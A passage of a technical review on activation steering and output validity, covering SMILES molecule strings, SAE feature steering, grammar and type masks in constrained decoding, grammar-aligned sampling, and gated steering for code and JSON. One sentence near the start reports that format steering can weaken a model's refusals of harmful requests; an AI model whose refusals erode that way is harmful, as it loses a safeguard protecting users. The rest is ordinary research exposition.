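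The method triggered no tool calls in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, even though the probe could identify requests that needed a tool from the model's activations, with an AUC of 0.9994. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering cannot make a model call tools if it lacks the ability. Panahi's experiments used a model of the same family and size, so their results may be due more to the model's small size than to JSON.

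Steering a model toward a format can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (ICML 2026) found this effect with vectors built from harmless data, including data for structured output.

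## Molecule strings and their exact validity checks

Chemists can write a molecule as a short line of text. A program can tell whether the line describes a possible molecule and, if so, calculate properties such as its weight. Researchers can therefore score the form of every steered output, and much of its content, without a human or a language model as judge. With a tool call, a program can check the format but not whether it was the right call to make.

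### How SMILES writes a molecule

The most common notation is SMILES, short for Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System. Jindal and Ju (2026), in *SMolLM*, give the example of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar:

`CC(=O)O`

Each C is a carbon atom and each O is an oxygen atom. SMILES leaves out most hydrogen atoms. Neighbouring letters share a single bond unless `=` marks a double bond or `#` a triple one. Parentheses enclose a branch, so both oxygens here are attached to the second carbon. A matching pair of digits closes a ring, so `C1CCCCC1` is a ring of six carbons.

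A molecule string is valid if its parentheses balance, its ring digits pair up and no atom has more bonds than its valence allows. Uncharged carbon can form four bonds, oxygen two and fluorine one. RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, checks these rules by trying to build the molecule.

| String | Grammar | Valence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CC(=O)O` | passes | passes | acetic acid |
| `CC(=O)N` | passes | passes | acetamide, a different molecule |
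| `CC(=OO` | fails | not reached | the parenthesis never closes |
| `C=C(=O)O` | passes | fails | the second carbon has five bonds |

Replacing the last O in `CC(=O)O` with N changes the content and keeps the string valid. But valence makes validity depend on content more than JSON's grammar does. Replacing the first O with F gives `CC(=F)O`, which is invalid even though its parentheses balance, because fluorine can't form a double bond. A vector that made fluorine more likely at every position would cause such errors.

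### How small models keep their strings valid

Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, trained a transformer with 25 million parameters on drug-like molecules. Almost all the strings it wrote were valid. They then switched off individual attention heads and counted the valid strings:

| Head switched off | Share of its attention on the matching opening token | Valid strings |
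|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 100% |
| Random heads, one at a time | – | 90.3% on average |
| Ring head in layer 2 | 30.7% | 79.6% |
| Ring head in layer 1 | 3.3% | 25.4% |
| Branch head in layer 2 | 49.0% | 63.7% |

The ring head that attended most to the opening digit mattered far less than one that hardly attended to it. Similarly, in the work on secure code, the heads with the most accurate probes did not have the largest effect.

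Jindal and Ju studied a much smaller model, with 206,000 parameters, that runs the same block of weights eight times per token. Switching off one head during the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points but left ring and valence errors unchanged, so an intervention can break one syntax rule without affecting the others. Switching off the whole first pass, however, lowered validity by only 0.5 points. Later passes can evidently match brackets without the first, so switching off part of a pass may do more harm than switching off all of it.

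Without intervention, 98.6% of this model's strings were valid, 1.0% had valence errors, 0.3% had ring errors and 0.1% had bracket errors. If more frequent errors reflect smaller logit leads, steering should cause valence errors first, but neither study tested this.

Varadi and colleagues steered along a valence direction. A linear probe at layer 3 predicted with 99% accuracy how many more bonds an atom could form, and they added the probe's direction at positions where the model chose a bond. At α = 2, the logit of a triple bond rose by 0.047 and that of a single bond fell by 0.007, which raises the odds of a triple bond over a single one by about 6%. Few choices changed, which they take as a sign that the model can still produce valid strings when its activations are disturbed. But a shift this small can change only very close decisions, so the result is weak evidence about stronger steering.

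### Steering toward a reference molecule

The same study tested whether SAE features could pull generation toward a chosen molecule. The method has four steps:

1. Run the reference molecule through the model and record each feature's highest activation at one layer.
2. Keep the five largest values and set the others to zero, which gives a list z_ref.
3. At each step of generation, add a multiple of this list to the current feature activations: z' = z + αz_ref.
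4. Convert z' back into a residual-stream vector and continue.

Varadi and colleagues used about 500 reference molecules, layers 0 to 5 and strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They generated 100 strings for each combination, or about 1.2 million in all, and recorded validity and Tanimoto similarity. This similarity compares lists of the small substructures in two molecules:

T = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of substructures in the two molecules, and c is the number they share. T is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they share no substructures.

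In most settings, the steered molecules resembled one another more than unsteered ones did. For some references, they also became more similar to the reference. Validity could fall at higher strengths and in deeper layers, especially when the reference was long or complex, and Varadi and colleagues warn that the drop can be drastic. They do not publish validity rates by layer or strength, so the benchmark does not identify a safe range. Their similarity plots show the references with the largest gains, chosen from experiments where at least half of the strings were valid, so up to half of the strings in a plotted experiment could be invalid.

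The similarity scores may also overstate how well steering works. An invalid string has no molecule to compare, so the scores cover only the valid strings. If steering breaks long strings more often than short ones, the remaining strings could be more alike even if the features contributed nothing.

Step 4 also replaces the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, but reconstruction alone kept at least 97.7% of strings valid at every layer, so any large drop in validity must come mainly from the added features. One likely reason is that the method adds the same features at every token, although many of them apply only at a particular position. For example, one feature is active on the second nitrogen of a urea group, and most active once the group is complete. Adding it at every token could make the model continue as if it had just finished a urea group. Features in deeper layers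 also depended more on the order in which a string lists its atoms, which may be why steering those layers reduced validity more.

### Larger models and a lenient score

In *SLIM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) steered larger models that edit an existing molecule to improve a property, such as its weight or its number of hydrogen-bond acceptors. They found the change in activations that most increased the probability of an improved molecule, averaged it over 5,000 training pairs, and kept the 200 SAE features that contributed most.

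Each model wrote five candidates for each of 500 molecules. An edit counted as a success if at least one candidate was valid, improved the property and stayed similar enough to the original. The table shows average success over eight properties, in percent, with a loose similarity threshold of 0.15 and a strict one of 0.65:

| Vector | Mistral-7B, loose / strict | DrugAssist (LLaMA-2-7B), loose / strict |
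|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 / 39.4 | 53.3 / 41.4 |
| Random | 71.1 / 39.9 | 54.2 / 43.4 |
| Difference in means | 70.4 / 37.7 | 54.5 / 42.7 |
| SLIM | 81.1 / 47.4 | 62.1 / 49.4 |

On Mistral, a random vector produced almost two thirds of SLIM's gain at the loose threshold. At the strict threshold it produced almost none, while SLIM still gained 8 points, so the direction of SLIM's vector matters. The random vector may have helped by making the five candidates more varied, since only one has to succeed.

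For the same reason, the score can stay high even if steering makes many more candidates invalid. If the five candidates were independent, a 28% success rate for each would be enough to reach 81.1%, because 1 − 0.72⁵ is about 0.81. Up to 72% of the candidates could then be invalid. Zhang and colleagues do not report validity separately, so their results show that steering can help find better molecules but not that it keeps the strings valid.

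### Features that respond to errors

If a model has a feature for invalid strings, suppressing it might repair them. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, looked for features that respond to errors in MolFormer, a model that reads SMILES but does not generate it. They introduced five kinds of error into 20,000 molecules, making about 300,000 pairs of valid and invalid strings:

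| Error | Example | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | `c1ccccc1` → `cccccc1` | A ring digit has no partner |
| Parentheses | `CC(C)O` → `CCC)O` | A branch closes without opening |
| Aromaticity | `c1ccoc1` → `c1ccoC1` | One atom of an aromatic ring (lower case) is marked as ordinary |
| Syntax | `CC(=O)CO` → `CC()CO` | A branch is empty |
| Valence | `CC(=O)CO` → `C=C(=O)CO` | A carbon has five bonds |

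They then counted the features whose average activation differed between valid and invalid strings by at least 0.8 standard deviations. Valence errors shifted the most features, and the other four kinds of error shifted few. Kenneth and colleagues attribute the valence shifts to features that respond to bond symbols, which these errors add or change, so the result does not mean that the model recognises impossible valences. Adding the same symbols where they are legal would show whether the features respond to the error itself.

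One feature in the last layer was more active for all five kinds of error, and Kenneth and colleagues suggest that it may detect validity. But it was also more active on valid strings that list a molecule's atoms in an unusual order, such as `OC(C)=O` for acetic acid, so it may detect unfamiliar strings rather than invalid ones. Reordering the atoms changed the model's features more than introducing errors did, because many early features track a token's position. A vector made by subtracting invalid strings from valid ones could pick up such differences in how the strings are written, just as a vector for Python can pick up length. Kenneth and colleagues did not steer with any of these features.

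### Molecules decoded from a single vector

Chemists faced a similar problem years before anyone steered language models. In *Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules* (2016), Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network whose first half compresses a SMILES string into a list of numbers and whose second half turns the list back into a string. They could then design a new molecule by changing the numbers and decoding the result.

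The decoded strings were often invalid. The review *Deep learning for molecular design* (2019) reports that about 75% of the autoencoder's strings were valid near known molecules, but 4% at random points. The original paper gives a range from 70% to less than 1%. Ordinary recurrent networks, which wrote SMILES one token at a time without decoding a chosen point, reached 94–98%. The decoder was trained on points that came from real molecules, and most random points are unlike them. A large steering strength can likewise push activations far from any the later layers received in training, although a steered language model still has its prompt and earlier tokens to use as context.

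Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues discarded the invalid strings afterwards. At 4% validity, that means decoding about 25 strings for each one kept.

A newer model called SMI-TED also compresses each molecule into one vector. In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) switched off its SAE features one at a time and sorted the decoded strings into unchanged, changed but valid, and invalid. Of 2,501 features, 749 produced new valid molecules. For example, switching off a feature for carbonyl groups replaced the carbonyl group with a carbon chain and kept the rest of the molecule. Features that produced more invalid strings also changed molecules less consistently.

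Cohen and colleagues also set individual neurons to their average values. Only 14 of 768 neurons ever gave an invalid string when changed this way, and none gave a new valid molecule. Validity can therefore stay high after an intervention simply because the intervention had no effect.

### Moving validity into the decoder or the notation

One remedy for invalid strings is to build a grammar into the decoder. Instead of writing characters, the decoder chooses grammar rules, such as "a branch is an opening parenthesis, a chain and a closing parenthesis". A single rule supplies both parentheses, so neither can be missing from a finished string. (Grammar masks bring a similar idea to language models.)

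The review reports that Kusner and colleagues raised validity from 0.7% to 7.2% by using a grammar, and that a decoder that also applied semantic constraints reached 43.5%. The gain from grammar alone was small because such a simple grammar can't pair ring digits across a whole string or count every atom's bonds.

The other remedy is to change the notation. In SELFIES, which Krenn and colleagues introduced in 2020, every string of legal symbols decodes to a valid molecule. The decoder tracks how many bonds the current atom can still form and weakens any bond that would exceed that number. For instance, `[F][=C]` specifies a double bond to fluorine, but the decoder makes it a single bond. Branches and rings have no closing symbol that could be omitted, because the decoder reads the symbols after their start as a length.

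With SELFIES, a steering error cannot make a string invalid, but it can still change the molecule. A misplaced symbol that RDKit would reject in SMILES instead produces a valid but unintended molecule, so a validity rate of 100% does not show whether steering has changed the molecules. Kenneth and colleagues cite Skinnider (2024), who argues that invalid SMILES are useful to generative models. One reason is that the invalid strings tend to be ones to which the model assigned low probability, so discarding them removes poor samples.

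Content therefore needs a separate test. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) steers a model trained on SELFIES with the weights of linear probes and measures the properties of the decoded molecules. It warns that such a model may encode shortcuts in the sequence instead of chemistry. For example, a vector for molecular weight might only make strings longer. On Mistral, even SLIM's random vector raised the success rate for increasing molecular weight from 51.4% to 86.8% at the loose threshold. A gain in a property is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents that property.

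General language models can also put one notation inside another. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for a SMILES string inside a JSON record. A JSON parser would accept the record even if the molecule had a carbon with five bonds.

### How much carries over to code

Checking valence resembles type checking, since both depend on what an earlier symbol allows and both can reject text that parses. But SMILES strings are short and use few symbols. Jindal and Ju's models had a vocabulary of 50 characters and a limit of 128 per string. If a molecule has 10 form tokens and steering leaves 98% of the strings valid, the same error rate per token would leave only about 67% of programs with 200 form tokens valid. A steering strength that looks safe for molecules could therefore be too high for code.

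The mechanisms may not transfer to code models either. Jindal and Ju limit their claims to SMILES, and even in their study, bracket matching depended on one head in the larger model but on several in the 53,000-parameter model. Code models have to handle many kinds of syntax along with names and ordinary language, and none of these studies tested whether they rely on similar heads.

A notation like SELFIES would also be less useful for programs. Its decoder could close every bracket and replace every undefined name with a defined one, so that the result always compiled. But each repair would be a guess about what the program should do, and only testing the program's behaviour could show that a guess was wrong.

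## Grammar masks and selective steering

SELFIES keeps every molecule string valid by changing the notation, but programs and JSON records have to stay in a notation that other software can read. Constrained decoding could keep steered output valid without changing the steering vector, by blocking illegal tokens as the model writes. Selective steering could also help by adding the vector only for some inputs or at some tokens.

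### One step of constrained decoding

Suppose a steered model has written `{"name": "Ada"` and now has to continue. The decoder chooses the next token as follows:

1. A parser reads the text so far and works out where it stands in the grammar. In this case it is inside an object, just after a complete value.
2. The parser lists every token after which the text could still be completed into valid JSON.
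3. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This filter is the mask.
4. The decoder divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

With made-up probabilities, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Steered model | Mask for JSON | Mask for a schema that requires "age" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| `,` | 30% | 75% | 100% |
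| `}` | 10% | 25% | 0% |

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) used an incremental parser in this way. The method works with both greedy decoding and sampling, but it needs the model's next-token probabilities, which anyone who can edit the model's activations normally has.

The second step is the hard one because, as *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains, a model's tokens don't line up with the symbols of the grammar. A single token such as `":` can end a string and add a colon, while a long keyword may take several tokens.

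Every output that reaches its end marker obeys the mask's rules, because the text starts out completable, every step keeps it that way, and the mask allows the end marker only when the text is complete. An output that hits a length limit first may still be invalid. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that a masked model can keep opening brackets and never finish.

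Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, measured this with TOML, a format for configuration files. With a mask for the full TOML grammar, 8.9% of Gemma-2-2B's outputs hit the 512-token limit, compared with none without the mask.

Strong steering makes this problem worse because it often causes repetition. Almost any text is legal inside a JSON string, so a model that gets stuck on one word can repeat it up to the length limit without the mask blocking a token.

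### Masks that check types

A grammar mask cannot prevent most faults in generated code. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that only about 6% of the compilation errors in TypeScript from six models were syntax errors, and the rest were type errors.

Their mask also tracks the declared variables and their types. In one example, CodeLlama 34B had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` takes text. A grammar mask accepts the model's own continuation, `, 10)`. The type mask rejects it, searches for operations that turn a number into text, and allows `.toString()`.

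Checking the whole vocabulary at every step was too slow for this mask, so Mündler and colleagues sampled one token, checked it, and sampled again only if it was illegal. With Gemma 2 2B, 99.4% of tokens passed on the first attempt. Generation still took about 40% to 50% longer than without the mask.

The table adds up the programs from all six models that failed to compile. The middle column assumes a perfect grammar mask that repairs every syntax error:

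| Problem set | No mask | Perfect grammar mask | Type mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 292 | 259 | 94 |
| MBPP | 248 | 233 | 117 |

Pass rates rose much less, by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. Some programs still failed because the model never finished writing them. In one, the mask kept CodeLlama from calling a function that doesn't exist, and the model then wrote an endless chain of conversions to text.

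These gains depend on how the researchers applied the mask. The mask doesn't support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without it and regenerated only the others. Biagiola and colleagues applied the same mask to every program, and Qwen2.5 32B's pass rate on HumanEval fell from 82.3% to 72.3%, while the share of its programs that compiled fell from 98.1% to 90.9%.

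The mask was rejecting valid programs. In one task, the model began a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined further down, which TypeScript permits but the mask does not. After `is`, the mask allowed only existing names, so the model wrote `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number, and the resulting program had correct types but gave wrong answers.

Even a tiny omission from the grammar can sharply reduce accuracy. The full TOML mask raised Gemma-2-2B's rate of exactly correct documents from 31.3% to 48.1%. But when Biagiola and colleagues forbade the optional space before an equals sign, the rate for the much larger Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because generation reached the time or token limit.

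It therefore seems safer to generate steered code without a mask first, and to regenerate with a mask only if the output fails to parse or compile.

### What a mask leaves unrepaired

A mask corrects a form token only if the wrong token is illegal at that point. In the earlier example of the value `"calm"`, strong steering put a comma where the closing quotation mark should have been. A comma is legal inside a string, so a JSON mask would allow it and the string would continue.

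For example, Panahi's broken record began with `[{"text: john@example.com, label": email}`. A JSON parser reads everything from `text` to `label` as one legal key, so a mask would first change the output at `email`, which needs a quotation mark. The repaired record would parse, but the address would be in the key instead of the value. A mask built from a schema would prevent this particular error by requiring a quotation mark right after `text`.

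The mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the content tokens it allows, since the decoder divides them all by the same Z. If steering has made a wrong name twice as likely as the right one, it is still twice as likely after masking. The mask therefore preserves both the intended effect of steering and any damage to the facts or the logic.

### How a mask distorts the choice between continuations

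Masking can also make the content worse. Suppose steering favours an unfamiliar library, so that the model starts with branch A, which imports it, 90% of the time. It starts with branch B, the familiar library, 10% of the time. Left to itself, the model finishes validly in 1% of cases after A and 90% of cases after B:

| Branch | Probability | Finishes validly | Chosen and valid | Share of valid outputs | Share with a mask |
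|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 90% | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

If a researcher generates many programs and discards the invalid ones, A makes up about 9% of the rest. With a mask, A makes up 90%, because both imports are legal and the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely it is. After A, the model has to follow one of the few valid continuations, which it would rarely have chosen otherwise. With greedy decoding, it would choose A every time. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the same fault, in which the decoder commits to an opening even when its most probable continuations are errors.

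Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, give a real case. A programmer using PyTorch 2.0 wants the rank of a matrix. The model prefers the function `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has:

| Function | Available | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | no | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

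The mask allows the first token, `matrix`, because other available functions begin with it. Two tokens later it blocks `rank`, which has 99.59% of the probability. The most probable token left is `power`, so the program calls a function that raises a matrix to a power.

The size of the distortion depends on how much probability the mask removes. Let p(s) be the probability that the model writes a valid output s without a mask, and let Zᵢ be the allowed share at step i. With the mask, the probability is

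q(s) = p(s) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

If the model gives illegal tokens almost no probability, every Zᵢ is close to 1 and the mask changes little. Steering that damages form tokens lowers Zᵢ, so the mask distorts the distribution of outputs most when the syntax is badly damaged. Suppose the mask removes 1% of the probability at each form token. The odds of a valid output with 200 form tokens, relative to one with 50, are then about 4.5 times what they would be if the researcher had discarded invalid outputs instead.

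### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues proposed a correction in 2024 under the name grammar-aligned decoding. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, give the rule:

p(t | valid) ∝ p(t) × c(t)

Here c(t) is the probability that the model, writing freely after token t, produces a valid output. In the example with two libraries, c is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B, which gives A its probability of 9%. An ordinary mask in effect sets c to 1 for every allowed token.

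Computing c exactly would mean adding up all possible continuations, so the methods estimate it or avoid computing it. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them whenever a sample reveals a dead end. It can take thousands of samples to approach the right distribution. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead take a masked output, cut it at some point and generate a new ending under the mask. They keep the old or the new version according to a rule based partly on the probability the model assigns to each.

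Parys and colleagues let the model write without a mask, discard invalid outputs and record all the illegal continuations along the way, so that later samples avoid them. The results follow the correct distribution exactly. They tested the method, CARS, with Llama-3.1-8B on questions that the model had to turn into database queries:

| Method | Queries with the right result | Samples per query |
|---|---|---|
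| Mask | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Discarding invalid outputs | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

So the ordinary mask lowered accuracy by about 5 points, while simply discarding invalid outputs avoided this loss but needed twice as many samples. Discarding works well only when valid outputs are common. For one set of test files in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, only 2 of 500 samples were valid, and valid outputs could be similarly rare from a heavily steered model.

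Li and colleagues let the decoder go back and change earlier tokens when most of the probability lies on illegal continuations. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B solved 65.4% of the problems with no mask, 64.2% with an ordinary type mask and 69.2% with a type mask and backtracking. But on MBPP, StarCoder2 7B did slightly worse with backtracking than with no mask, which they attribute to the limits of the type mask.

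Learning c in advance takes less computation. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained a small classifier on 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar to predict from the parser's state and the next token whether an output will be valid. On average, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, at about the same speed. It did worse than an ordinary mask on one of four database queries. The classifier would need retraining for each steering vector and strength, because steering changes how often the model's outputs are valid. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model itself with the mask on, so it loses steering's advantage of leaving the weights unchanged.

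All these methods restore the relative probabilities of the model they are applied to. If steering has damaged the content of that model's output, they reproduce the damage. They can also cancel the steering. In the example with two libraries, the vector raises use of the new library to 90%, but the correction lowers it to 9% because the steered model writes so few valid programs with that library. The mask keeps the new library but forces the model into improbable code. Getting both the new library and good code requires a vector that does less damage.

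### Steering only some inputs

Conditional steering limits the damage by not steering on some inputs. Lee and colleagues (2024) are usually credited with the idea. Their method, CAST, steers only if the cosine similarity between the activations and a reference vector exceeds a threshold (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*). ASA uses a similar gate, which determines once per request whether to encourage a tool call.

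A gate could also steer only when a probe predicts that the program will be wrong, but this helps only if the probe is precise enough. Tahimic and Cheng's vector increases the number of correct programs only if fewer than about 22% of the steered programs were already correct. About 30% of the programs that their error predictor flagged were correct, so steering only those would still have broken more programs than it repaired. A net gain would require a more precise predictor or a vector with a better ratio of repairs to breakages.

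### Steering only some tokens

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues let the strength vary from token to token. For an ordinary steering vector, their rule comes to

h' = h + g(h)αv

The gate g(h), a value between 0 and 1, comes from a classifier trained to separate texts that need steering from neutral ones. In tests on toxic text, gated steering reduced toxicity with less harm to the model's other abilities than uniform steering.

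This gate might not protect syntax. The researchers trained it on activations averaged over whole texts, because they had no labels for individual tokens. A gate trained the same way on insecure and secure programs could detect insecure code and still steer at every bracket in it. A parser can automatically label every token of code as form or content, so training a gate on single tokens should be easier for code than for toxicity.

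Another option is to steer only where the unsteered model is uncertain, meaning that its top token has a small lead. In the `"calm"` example, a threshold of 3 would allow steering at the word, which leads by 0.5, and prevent it at the closing quotation mark, which leads by 8. Even a shift of 9 would then leave the quotation mark in place, unless the earlier steered tokens changed its lead through attention. Measuring the unsteered lead at each token requires running the layers above the steering point twice. DIRECTER uses a similar method, adjusting its steering strength according to how plausible the next token is.

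Certainty separates form from content imperfectly. Models often have low confidence in how many closing parentheses to write, so the gate would steer there, where a small shift can cause an error. It would also block steering against a fact that the model predicts with high confidence. A grammar mask covers the first weakness by blocking extra closing parentheses. The gate protects the closing quotation mark, which the mask cannot do because the grammar allows the string to continue.

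### Testing a gate and a mask together

Panahi tried steering and masking separately, and the other steering experiments discussed so far include no reported results with a grammar mask. A suitable test of the combination would have a model write JSON records with several factual fields, whose right answers are known, and one free-text field. The vector would change the tone of the free text. Researchers could then measure the change in tone, the validity of the JSON and the damage to the factual fields separately on the same outputs.

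The test needs four kinds of steering:

- none
- the vector at every generated token
- the vector only at uncertain tokens
- a random vector of the same length at every generated token

Each would run with and without a mask built from the schema, which gives eight conditions. The steering should be strong enough that applying it constantly makes about 30% of unmasked records invalid, because otherwise the mask would have nothing to fix. With 1,000 records per condition, chance would seldom make the validity rates of two conditions differ by more than about 4 percentage points. Records that hit the length limit should be counted separately.

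If the mask restores valid syntax and the factual fields are as accurate as they are without steering, the vector damaged only the syntax. If the records parse but the facts are wrong, the mask has hidden the damage. Gated steering would be the better remedy if it changed the tone and kept the syntax and facts intact without a mask. The researchers should also record how much probability the mask removes at each token, to show which parts of the syntax break first.
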